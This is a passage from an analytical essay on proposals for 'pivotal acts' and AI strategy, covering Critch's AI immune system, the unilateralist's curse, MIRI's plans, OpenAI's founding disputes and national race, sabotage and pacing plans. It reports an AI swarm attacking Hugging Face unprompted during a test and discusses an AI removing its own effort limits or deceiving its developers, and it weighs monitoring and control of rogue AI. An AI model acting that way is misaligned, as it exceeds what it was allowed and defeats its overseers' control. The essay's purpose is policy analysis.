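A company with such a plan has to hire people who will tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. Critch expects other institutions to notice this and stop cooperating. As the company grew, its feeling of "us against the world" would weaken, and new employees with ordinary opinions might be suspected of not supporting the plan. If the team obtained a powerful technology, it would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. In his June 2022 follow-up, Critch points out that managers would also have to worry about their own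 staff, because someone willing to invade other people's property for the greater good might sneak out with a thumb drive and try to use an AGI against their employer.

People change jobs and talk, so rival developers would learn that the company was willing to break into their buildings and destroy their equipment. Critch expects them to fear for their physical safety as well as their share of the future, and so to race harder and take more risks. Christiano adds that governments would correctly see a company powerful enough to restrict computers everywhere as a threat to their own existence.

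These are predictions, and Critch gives no example of a laboratory that failed this way. He says that the successful companies of the time, including OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy, although he had met at least a dozen people who sincerely did. Still, companies would be unlikely to ignore a competitor that planned to destroy them.

A defender of pivotal acts, commenting on Critch's follow-up, argued that a policy can make a project less likely to cause a disaster while making disaster more likely overall. For example, when the FDA blocked COVID tests early in the pandemic, it prevented some harm from bad tests, but the lack of testing did much more harm. The defender also worried that if pivotal acts were taboo, a group that needed one would rush into it at the last minute, with no earlier analysis to draw on. On this view, even someone who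 saw only a 10% chance that such an act would be necessary should want people to have thought it through. This is a good argument for discussing pivotal acts openly, but a much weaker one for any company adopting a pivotal act as its plan, and most of the harms in Critch's account come from such plans.

Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, for instance if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely. He prefers precise methods, such as non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses. But he does not want AGI developers to be the ones planning to build such tools, partly because the AGI that prescribed or carried out the operation might itself be deceptive. A developer would also be judging its own competitors. Countries similarly let inspectors, rather than rival firms, close dangerous factories, though it is less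 clear who would fill the inspector's role when the factory is in another country.

### Pivotal processes and the AI immune system

Critch's alternative is a "pivotal process", in which many institutions together bring about the change that a pivotal act would impose. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the whole internet, including satellites and household devices, becomes far more secure, and a network of pulse emitters physically disables any equipment that appears to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everybody, but a pivotal process if several states and companies designed the emitters and installed them in their own jurisdictions.

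Critch claims that a distributed process is safer because it can happen piece by piece, and easier because nobody alarms others by trying to change the whole world alone. He doesn't claim that the system would be enough to make humanity safe, or that the coordination will succeed. He agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak act would work, but he infers that no single actor should use a dangerous amount of power, while Yudkowsky infers that somebody must.

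Yudkowsky asked who would run such a system, how it would treat countries that refused monitoring, and whether AI drones would kill political leaders who opposed the plan. He thought the proposal sounded less scary than burning GPUs only because it was vaguer.

In the ensuing discussion, a commenter who had worked on hardware and software systems thought that engineers could make a monitoring network quite hard to hack, but every detector makes mistakes, and this one's mistakes would set off a weapon. If an American system flagged a rogue AI in Russia or China, firing at it would amount to an attack on a nuclear power. Another participant doubted that anyone could build a good enough detector. An imprecise one would either shut down harmless computers everywhere or miss rogue AIs. A precise one would probably need constant updates to recognise new kinds of AI, and every update would give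 an attacker another way in.

Spreading the work across countries would remove some of the coercion, but not the most important kind, which is against countries that refuse to join. Suppose twenty countries install emitters on their own territory under their own laws. Their residents have to comply, as they do with other laws, but no country is forcing another, and no single group can turn the system against everyone. A twenty-first country that refuses to join can still build an AGI that kills people in the other twenty. The twenty can accept the risk, offer the country something in return for joining, or use force. If they use force, they are coercing that country just as a single group carrying out a pivotal act would.

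The coalition would also have to decide who controls the emitters. If each country controls its own, it can quietly exempt its favourite laboratory. A central body with the power to overrule members would leave fewer gaps, but it would be closer to the single authority that Critch wanted to avoid. The coalition would still have an advantage over a company acting alone, because twenty governments with different interests would probably demand better evidence before using force.

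### The unilateralist's curse

The number of people who must agree to an action matters for a mathematical reason. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of agents who can each take an action that affects all the others. They all care only about the common good, but any of them may misjudge whether the action would serve it. If each acts on their own judgement, the most optimistic agent decides for everybody, so harmful actions happen more often than they should.

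Suppose each of *n* actors has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, and their errors are independent. The chance that all of them refrain is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* = 0.1, this is 41% for five actors and 65% for ten.

*The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper by Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), models the errors in more detail. Each actor's estimate of the act's value contains a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each actor has about a 16% chance of thinking the act beneficial, and with four actors the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 50%.

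The remedy is to demand a stronger case before acting. If the true values of possible acts are also normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1, a lone actor should go ahead whenever its estimate is above zero. If two actors can act, each should go ahead only when its estimate is above 0.54, and if four can, only when it is above 1. Sensible bidders at an auction similarly offer less than they think an item is worth, because the winner is often whoever most overestimated it.

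Bostrom and his co-authors call this kind of restraint a principle of conformity. Actors might follow it by pooling their evidence, by taking other people's disagreement as a sign that they themselves are mistaken, or by deferring to the group's decision while still privately disagreeing. Even letting only the tallest person decide would remove the bias, because the decision would then depend on one person's judgement instead of the most optimistic judgement in the group.

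Several companies with controllable AGIs would be in this position if each could carry out a pivotal act. The real case is probably worse than the model, which assumes that everyone is altruistic and that the act is equally valuable whoever performs it. A company that carried out a pivotal act might gain control of the world, which gives it a strong incentive to overestimate the benefits. The result would also depend heavily on whose AI it was.

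But Yudkowsky can use the same mathematics. Any of several groups can build AGI alone, and the group that goes first may be the one most mistaken about its safety. If ten companies each have an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging a lethal AGI to be safe, there is a 65% chance that at least one switches it on. Bostrom and colleagues also note that the curse works in reverse when any single party can spoil a joint effort. If a treaty needs ten signatures and each country has an independent 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there is again a 65% chance that at least one refuses. The curse therefore counts against requiring unanimity as well as against letting each company decide for itself. A majority vote does much better than either, provided that the voters can make the minority comply.

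These figures all hold only if errors are independent. Staff at AI companies read the same papers, move between the same employers and may ask similar AI models for advice, so their mistakes are likely to be correlated. If ten actors always made the same mistakes, the chance of a wrongful act would fall from 65% to 10%, the same as for one actor. If they shared a single judgement half the time and judged independently otherwise, the chance would be about 38%.

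But correlation also makes consultation less useful. If five actors each have a 10% chance of wrongly approving a harmful act, the chance that a majority approves it is under 1% when their judgements are independent, but 10% when they always think alike, because their agreement then adds no information beyond a single opinion. A developer that wanted a real check on its judgement would have to ask people who did not share its assumptions, such as foreign governments or its own harshest critics.

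Some writers think the curse is less serious than it sounds. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, accepts the mathematics but thinks institutions often keep the problem under control. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should almost certainly pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch them. Most entrepreneurs are wrong about their ideas, yet society benefits from their trying. Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for new technologies, under-regulated fields and small risks of enormous harm, and he says future AI is all three. A pivotal act fits this description even better than AI in general, since nobody could stop it at a later stage.

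### The AI that carries out the act

Even a developer with everyone's agreement would still have to trust its AI. Bensinger thinks that if anyone is going to build an AGI, the obvious use for it is to prevent other AGIs from destroying the world. But unless there are major breakthroughs in alignment, he expects even the most safety-conscious developers to fail to remove the dangerous tendencies from a system capable of this. Like Yudkowsky, he would start with an AI that does a single limited task instead of one that pursues the full range of human values, but he considers even that substantially difficult to do safely.

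Pivotal acts are difficult partly because the promising ones seem to need new science, such as nanotechnology. Developers can't let an AI fail at building nanotechnology a million times in training, so it has to learn on cheaper and safer tasks, and both its skill and its good behaviour then have to carry over to the real task. Developers can't rehearse the act itself either. As Yudkowsky puts it, nobody gets a thousand failed attempts at burning all GPUs, because people will notice.

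One proposed safeguard is to train the AI to stop whenever it approaches a dangerous subject. Bensinger expects this either to fail or to cripple the system, because dangerous and useful subjects are so entangled in real problems. Another is to limit how hard the AI tries, but he warns that it may prefer to remove the limit or build a system without one.

Christiano thinks the leap from training to reality largely doesn't exist. He expects early systems to learn small tasks with quick feedback and then combine these skills in large projects, working alongside many people at first. This is a plausible account of how AI might come to build complicated things, but it is less reassuring about the moment when an AI first has the power to defeat every rival, because that situation is hard to practise on a small scale.

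One step in the argument for a pivotal act can therefore make another less plausible. The more power it takes to stop all rivals, the more convincing it is that no weak AI could do it, but the less likely it is that anyone could control an AI that could. Whether the attempt is worthwhile then depends on humanity's chance of survival without it. An act with a 70% chance of killing everyone leaves a 30% chance of survival, which is triple humanity's chance if it was otherwise 10%, but half if it was otherwise 60%. The developer would have to estimate both the act's risk and humanity's chance without it in a hurry, and this calculation counts survival under a permanent tyranny as a success.

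With allies, a developer would need a less powerful AI. One of Critch's commenters described a trade-off between technical and political ability, in which someone who could build a perfectly aligned superintelligence in a basement would need no political support and someone who already ruled the world would need no special technology. Realistic plans need some of both. A developer backed by several governments could leave inspections and export controls to them and give its AI a smaller job, which a weaker and safer system might manage. Critch's coalition could therefore reduce the technical danger of the act as well as the danger of one group ruling alone.

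### Defence and gradual safety work

Another of Critch's commenters challenged the premise, which Critch accepts, that an unsafe AGI project would eventually cause extinction if the world let it continue. The commenter suggested that safe AIs might be able to limit the damage done by unsafe ones, in which case nobody would have to stop rivals from building AGI. The leading safe AI could produce vaccines against engineered viruses, help hostile groups reach compromises, and threaten to shut down any AI that actively tried to harm large numbers of people. Such a threat arguably breaks far fewer norms than shutting the AI down in advance. The safe AI's influence might also grow peacefully, because its owner would be ahead in research and in the market.

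Christiano's version relies on many contributions, none of which has to be pivotal. Aligned AIs could advance alignment research and convincingly demonstrate what unaligned ones might do. They could also use up the "free energy" that an unaligned AI might otherwise exploit to grow explosively, by which he presumably means things like unsecured computers and easy profits. If aligned AIs had already fixed most security holes and taken most of the good investments, a new unaligned AI would have much less to exploit.

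Attack may be easier than defence, since a defender has to protect everyone from every possible disease while an attacker needs only one that works. The commenter who proposed defence granted that attack often has the advantage, but thought that a big enough lead could make up for it. The same commenter also noted that safety takes time and money, so a careful leader may not stay in the lead. Deterrence, meanwhile, works only on those who know that they are attacking. A laboratory that releases a lethal AI believing it is safe will ignore threats against releasing lethal AIs, and the AI itself may not care about retaliation if it expects to win.

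Defence also depends on pausing AI progress at a level where it may be hard to stop. The defenders need AIs that can do research on their own but are not yet much more competent than people. A passage in the discussion around *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* suggests that progress could be gradual and predictable up to that point, and then jump to superintelligence unless somebody interrupts it. To stay at that level long enough to build defences, competing companies would have to restrain themselves or each other, but a plan based on defence was supposed to make that coordination unnecessary.

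Finally, defences have to hold for as long as anyone can build an unsafe AI, so a plan based on them needs to explain how the danger would end. It might end if alignment methods became so good and so cheap that hardly anyone had a reason to build an AI without them. Kulveit hopes commercial incentives will push in roughly this direction. Someone might still build an unsafe AI out of malice or carelessness. Stopping that person would take monitoring and occasionally force, but against a few offenders instead of every developer in the world.

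## Plans that institutes, companies and governments have put forward

Hardly anyone has published a plan for a pivotal act under that name, but several institutes, companies and official bodies have proposed that some group get far enough ahead in AI to decide how everyone else develops it. Others have worried in private that a competitor would do so. The main questions about each plan are who would gain control, over whom, by what means, and what would happen afterwards. The plans are usually clear about who would gain control but vague about what would happen afterwards.

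### MIRI, from building a friendly AI to seeking a halt

Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute. They set out to create a friendly, self-improving AI, at first as quickly as possible, because they assumed that an AI more intelligent than people would also be more moral. Yudkowsky later decided that this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to alignment, though it kept open the option of building the AI itself. MIRI's 2013 mission statement put research, public awareness and advice first. It added that MIRI would, "as necessary", build a smarter-than-human intelligence with humane and stable goals, which left a small nonprofit to judge when that was necessary.

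In MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017), the institute reported that its senior staff expected AGI sooner than before, and that it would keep some new research private at least until late 2017 so as not to hasten AGI. That December it published an outline of how the world might survive AGI's arrival. The authors reasoned backwards from a good long-run future. In chronological order, their steps were roughly these:

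1. A careful AGI project gets ahead of the others and understands its own system well.
2. It builds a "minimal aligned AGI", with just enough ability to end the acute risk period, which is MIRI's term for the time in which some actor could cause extinction by building AGI.
3. This task-directed AGI carries out a fairly small set of science and engineering tasks, and the resulting technology ends the acute risk period.
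4. A stable period follows, in which people can improve their judgement and solve alignment for more autonomous systems.
5. Humanity decides what long-run future it wants.

MIRI left decisions about the long-term future for the last step because it thought people knew very little about what a good one would look like, and that anyone who hurried to lock in their own idea of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. This order guards against one kind of tyranny, but only if the project gives up its advantage, or at least doesn't use it, once the danger is over.

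The outline leaves open who would be in charge. MIRI thought the developer might be anything from a small Silicon Valley startup to a large multinational collaboration. It should have strong operational security, keep its research private, emphasize alignment heavily, and have "trustworthy command" and "a commitment to the common good". MIRI later explained that trustworthy command meant that everyone in charge understood how difficult and dangerous alignment is, and that non-technical managers could not interfere if the technical leaders needed to delete the code or abandon the project. Commitment to the common good included "real" moral humility. These conditions all concern the project's internal workings, so a project could meet them all without anyone outside knowing it existed, let alone being able to stop it. MIRI said it knew of no project that met them all.

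Rob Bensinger explained in *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”* that the outline described what MIRI would be "least surprised to see happen in the world, conditional on good outcomes". Some readers had taken it for MIRI's own plan, but MIRI was not trying to develop AGI. He also explained that "minimal aligned AGI" meant doing a great deal of safety work and keeping the system's abilities to a minimum, since each additional ability is one more thing to align. Other readers had misread the phrase as "minimally aligned AGI" and thought MIRI was recommending as little safety work as possible. When a reader asked for the further detail MIRI had promised to publish about the outline, the reply was that some of the topics were sensitive and that MIRI had repeatedly failed to word its thoughts in a way it felt comfortable publishing.

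MIRI staff did recommend this kind of plan to others, so I would not give the disclaimer too much weight. After *AGI Ruin* appeared, one of them advised groups at the frontier of AI development to aim for whichever pivotal act was easiest to align, while saying that MIRI as an organisation had no plan for solving alignment. Another participant objected that pivotal acts require enormously good judgement, and that people who choose to work on making AI more powerful have generally shown bad judgement by doing so.

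In 2023 MIRI's first priority became an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. It had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the public and politicians had reacted to warnings about extinction more sensibly than it expected. Without such an agreement, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical ability to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field if they later decided to. It thought these efforts were very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than any other plan it knew of.

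Under a halt, governments would share control, which is very different from one company acting alone, but it would still involve force. In a 2023 article for *TIME*, Yudkowsky wrote that countries should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even one in a country that had not signed the agreement. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, proposed making it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Both men had already said that people at their present level of intelligence should not attempt alignment at all. After a halt, they would rather enhance human intelligence first and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

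In the book's online supplement, *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead* replies to people who want the good guys to win the race. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI researchers unfavourably with the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who had a device that physicists understood and a safety manual, even though they ignored it. They conclude that it makes no difference who builds superintelligence, since "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." In 2017 MIRI thought that a sufficiently careful leader might save the world, so it mattered a lot who led. It abandoned that hope because it became more pessimistic about alignment, not because it became more worried about tyranny. If alignment turned out to be easier than MIRI thinks, its main argument against racing would fail, and who wins would matter again.

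### OpenAI and the fear of an "AGI dictatorship"

OpenAI's founders worried from the start about who would develop advanced AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the startup investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost definitely impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. The exchange appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of messages made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and the company's replies. A month later Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it "for the good of the world". When it wasn't obvious what that meant, five people would decide: Altman, Musk, Bill Gates, and the internet billionaires Pierre Omidyar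 and Dustin Moskovitz.

The founders also had a more decentralised idea of safety. Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote in 2016 that many agents with about the same capabilities could keep any one bad actor in check. Musk was especially afraid of DeepMind, the Google-owned laboratory that Demis Hassabis runs, and complained of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

By 2017 OpenAI's founders had realised how much computing power they would need and were negotiating over a for-profit company that could raise the money. On 13 September Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He wanted the board to grow to about 12 people, or 16 if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world". With 16 members, his side would have seven votes and he would have 25% influence, which was his minimum. He added that if everyone else they had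 asked to join the board was truly against them, they should probably lose.

A week later Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, objected in an email to Musk that the structure gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk had said he didn't want that, but they wrote that he had shown in the negotiations that absolute control was extremely important to him. They shared his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship", and so thought it was a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk "could become a dictator" if he chose to. They also rejected his assurance that their ability to leave was their greatest power, because the company would matter much more than any individual once it was clearly on its way to AGI. They questioned Altman's motives too, asking why the title of chief executive was so important to him and how AGI connected to his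 political goals. Musk replied nine minutes later that he had had enough.

The argument about leaving seems to me the most valuable part of the email, because it applies to any promise of temporary control. Musk's colleagues could restrain him in 2017 because he needed them. He would have needed them less as the company got closer to AGI, so he could have broken his promise most easily when it mattered most. Brockman and Sutskever also admitted that they had not seriously considered what success would mean, because doing so had seemed hubristic, and that they had let the prospect of financial return drive their decisions. OpenAI then had perhaps a hundred employees at most. If its founders could neglect the question of control for two years while constantly talking about AGI, other companies may well have neglected it too.

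These messages show that people who knew both Hassabis and Musk thought an AGI company could lead to dictatorship, and took the possibility seriously enough to risk losing their main funder. None of them is evidence that either man was planning to seize power. In January 2018 Brockman argued that it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies, and proposed that OpenAI adopt a "better red than dead" outlook, after the Cold War slogan for preferring communist rule to nuclear war.

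Musk's case against OpenAI came to trial in California in spring 2026 and added testimony about the same dispute. According to Fortune (2026), Altman said OpenAI was started partly because no one person should control AGI, however good their intentions. He recalled that when his co-founders asked Musk what would happen to his control after he died, Musk said perhaps it should pass to his children. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) adds that, by Altman's account, Musk said he wanted control only in the early days but would not sign a contract saying so. In Reuters' *Musk wanted $80 billion to colonize Mars, OpenAI president testifies at trial* (2026), Brockman says Musk wanted full control partly to help him raise money for a Mars colony.

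Altman and Brockman were defendants, so they had a strong motive to make Musk look dangerous. ABC News reported that each side accused the other of seeking control. It also reported that the AI researcher Stuart Russell testified that whichever company developed AGI first would have a very big and growing advantage. The court did not settle any of this. The jury found that Musk had sued too late. Its role was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, according to Engadget's *The jury in the OpenAI case has ruled against Elon Musk*. Musk said he would appeal.

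The trial also revisited November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, but he was back in his job within days. Two former board members testified to concerns about his truthfulness, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* (2026). The board had the legal power to remove him but could not make his removal last, and this was years before OpenAI had anything that could overpower a government.

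### An American or allied lead

Other writers would rather give control to a government. The best-known proposal is *Situational Awareness* (2024) by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. He thought no startup could handle superintelligence and expected the US government to be running some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He also thought a lead of even a year or two might be militarily decisive, so the core infrastructure "must be controlled by America, not some dictator in the Middle East".

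Aschenbrenner thought the United States could spend part of its lead on safety, though a two-month lead would be too short for this. It could also use the lead to offer its rivals a deal, in which they would give up their own superintelligence projects in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that America would not use the technology to attack them. He preferred a government to a private company because a government has a chain of command and constitutional checks, whereas a chief executive with a superintelligence would answer to almost nobody. This is a good reason for Americans to prefer their government to a company, but it is less reassuring to people elsewhere, who cannot vote American leaders out or sue them for breaking the promise.

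In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The government would sign multi-year contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Secretary of Defense would give their supplies the highest national priority. The commission did not say who would command the AGI or what the country should do with it.

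A month earlier, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, had proposed a broader plan, which he called an "entente strategy", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, even if temporary, by securing its supply of chips, developing AI quickly, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. It would then use AI to gain military superiority (the "stick") and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported its strategy (the "carrot"). As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would find it better to stop competing than to fight a stronger opponent. At best, Amodei hoped, the result might be an "eternal 1991", with democracies permanently ahead. He acknowledged that this would be very difficult and would take extraordinarily wise decisions about balancing carrot and stick.

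An entente differs from burning all GPUs in that many governments would share control, they would use persuasion as well as force, and their opponents would have time to negotiate. But if it worked, the outcome would be similar, because the coalition would be strong enough to stop anyone else from competing. A dissatisfied country could accept the terms or face what Amodei describes as a superior foe.

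All these proposals assume that the United States is in a race with China that one side can win. China's government announced in 2017 that it wanted the country to be a world leader in AI by 2030. But Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes evidence that the American account of a race misrepresents China's priorities, and traces how American companies used that account to resist regulation and win military contracts. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovations such as facial recognition would leave America behind. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America calls it an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, discussing the export controls that the United States imposed from October 2022, similarly objects that the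 advantages China was supposed to gain by reaching AGI first remained unspecified.

Because AI companies are self-interested, their statements that America must win are weak evidence about China. The fear may still be correct, and a race can become real once both governments believe in it.

### Two arguments that the race defeats itself

Max Tegmark, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI and other large risks, replied to Amodei within weeks in *The Hopium Wars* (2024). He argued that the entente would produce a suicide race, because if nobody knows how to control AGI, both sides lose as soon as either one builds it. He proposed that each country protect itself by imposing safety standards on its own companies, while letting them keep developing what he calls tool AI, systems that do specific jobs under human control. America and China would then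 both have reason to persuade other countries to adopt similar standards.

Tegmark's argument is convincing if alignment is as hard as he thinks, but it won't persuade someone who expects the leader to solve alignment with a year to spare. That person should worry more about dominance, because a coalition that can control its superintelligence can use it against other people.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman deal with both possibilities in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025). They begin with two assumptions that people who favour a race tend to share. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage. The other is that governments are rational and understand this. They then draw three conclusions from the same assumptions:

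- **The race could start a war.** If China's leaders believe that an American superintelligence would leave them defenceless, they have a strong reason to attack the project before it succeeds. America would have the same reason to attack a Chinese project.
- **The winner could lose control.** A system powerful enough to defeat any army could presumably defeat its makers too if they had failed to align it, and they would have been hurrying.
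- **The winner's own democracy might not survive.** Whoever commanded a system that could overpower foreign states could probably overpower Congress, the courts and rival parts of the armed forces.

Racing becomes more dangerous as the reason for it grows stronger. Someone who doubts that superintelligence would be decisive can dismiss all three conclusions, but then has much less reason to race.

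Katzke and Futerman also dispute the usual comparison with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. They think governments face a trust dilemma, in which each side would most like both to hold back, and races only because it fears the other will. To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose a country values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, a race between both at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. It should hold back if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other side will too. If racing alone were worth 5 instead of 3, it should race however much it trusted the other side.

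The required trust also depends on how bad a race would be. If a race is worth only 0.25 to each side, because it will probably kill everyone, each side needs only a 20% chance that the other will hold back. Governments that came to agree with Yudkowsky and Soares would therefore find a treaty easier to reach. They would also need to inspect each other, which could justify the trust. The hard case is a government that is confident it can control its own superintelligence and would enjoy being dominant, because it really is in a prisoner's dilemma.

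### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the danger of attack by a rival could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then chief executive of the AI data company Scale AI. They argue that rivals would act against a state that made a bid for AI dominance. If the bid succeeded, the other states would be at its mercy, and if the state lost control of its AI, everyone might die. Either way, the others have reason to sabotage the project. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

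A state could start with espionage, move on to covert cyberattacks that spoil a rival's training run, then attack the power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* argues that this is easy enough that the great powers are already in such a standoff. To make it more stable, the paper suggests spelling out how each side would escalate and building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. It objects to a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because everyone would notice it, and because the plan assumes that rivals would accept permanent inferiority or extinction without trying to prevent either. According to Transformer, Wang, one of the paper's co-authors, had bought a full-page newspaper advertisement less than two months before it came out, telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". The two positions can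 be compatible, since the paper also recommends competing hard in chips, drones and the wider economy, but it opposes any country winning the war outright.

The comparison with nuclear weapons is weaker than the name suggests. Nuclear deterrence works because a country can retaliate after an attack. A country that wants to sabotage a superintelligence has to recognise the dangerous project in time to act beforehand. A data centre carrying out a decisive training run might look much like one that serves ordinary customers. And if most progress comes from better algorithms, bombing one data centre would not undo that progress.

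The history of nuclear programs offers some evidence about whether states would attack a rival's AI projects. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the Stuxnet computer worm later wrecked Iranian centrifuges, but neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons. The United States considered attacking China's nuclear facilities in the early 1960s, before China had a bomb, and decided against it. Covert sabotage of a superpower's AI projects therefore seems likely to me, though it might delay the leader by only months. Open bombing seems much less likely.

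Even so, the threat weakens the case for a pivotal act by any single company. The Chinese government would see a company's plan to stop all its rivals as an American bid for dominance, whatever the founders intended, and could respond with everything on Hendrycks's list. The company would have to hide its plan from foreign intelligence services and its own government, or act too quickly for either to react.

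### Amodei's turn to pacing

Amodei kept to most of his entente position into 2026. In his January essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he wrote that "stopping or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". He argued that if democracies held back, authoritarian countries would carry on and nobody could make them stop. In Semafor's summary, democracies had to outpace autocracies while moving carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe.

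He was also more specific about what the coalition could do with its lead. As The Decoder reported, he considered mass surveillance and mass propaganda completely illegitimate when a government directs them at its own people, and wanted new laws or even a constitutional amendment to prevent them. But he thought democracies should use AI against autocracies to "win the information war" and to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". Democracies could use the same tools on their own citizens, and only the law would prevent it.

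In May 2026 Anthropic repeated in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI, and urged America and its allies not to squander their advantage in computing power. But four months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it was helping to build its successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without anyone asking them to. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet.

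Amodei's plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout. He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when studying alignment on AI models would have been like studying human psychology on bacteria.

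In eight months he went from calling a substantial slowdown untenable to asking for one. He still wanted to keep America's lead, and promised that pacing would not sacrifice it. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes him as caught between the fear of moving too fast and the fear of letting China catch up.

Whether they slow down or stop, the democracies can gain only as much time for safety work as they are ahead, and less if they want to stay ahead. Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead and Chinese companies continue at their current speed. If the American companies halve their speed, China catches up after 24 months, in which the Americans make 12 months' worth of progress, so they gain 12 extra months for safety work. If they stop altogether, China catches up after 12 months, and they again gain 12. They could gain more if Chinese companies depend on copying them, since slowing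 the leaders would then slow the followers. Otherwise, a longer delay requires China's agreement, and so depends mostly on the third step, the one about which Amodei is least confident.

Pacing is the mildest of these plans and the least like a pivotal act. The companies would begin by restraining themselves, and the evaluators' job would be to check and report.

| Plan | Who would gain control? | Over whom? | By what means? | What would happen afterwards? |
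|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's 2017 outline | A careful AGI project of any size | Anyone who could build a dangerous AGI | Technology from a minimal aligned AGI | A stable period, then a choice of long-run future |
| International halt | Governments acting together | Everyone with more than a few advanced chips | A treaty, monitoring and, if necessary, airstrikes | Smarter people try alignment again |
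| Musk's 2017 proposal | Musk, then a board of up to about 16 | OpenAI and any AGI it built | Shares and board seats | The board would decide |
| Aschenbrenner's national project | The US government | Rival states | A decisive lead and a deal | Rivals share the benefits but have no superintelligence of their own |
| Entente | A coalition of democracies | Autocracies | Chip controls, military superiority, shared benefits | An "eternal 1991" |
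| Deterrence by sabotage | No single state | Any state that bids for dominance | Espionage, cyberattacks, bombing | A standoff of unknown length |
| Pacing | AI companies and democratic governments | Themselves first, then other countries by agreement | Evaluators, common limits, diplomacy | Slower development with better safeguards |

Critics of the pacing plan mostly attacked its answer to who would be in control. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but asked whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He noted that Amodei wanted to slow a race that his own company, Anthropic, was winning, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. A shared limit on the pace of AI development does tend to favour whoever is ahead when it takes effect. Amodei could fairly answer that he was asking for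 government involvement, and that outside evaluators help the public more than they help Anthropic.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepted that America could not simply stop while China went on, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. He asked which capabilities the lead should be in, how large it had to be, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. He also asked how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume America would still control an AI powerful enough to make those other factors irrelevant. These questions are close to those Katzke and Futerman raised about a national project, and Amodei's change of mind about speed does not answer them.

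### Responses from Washington and Beijing

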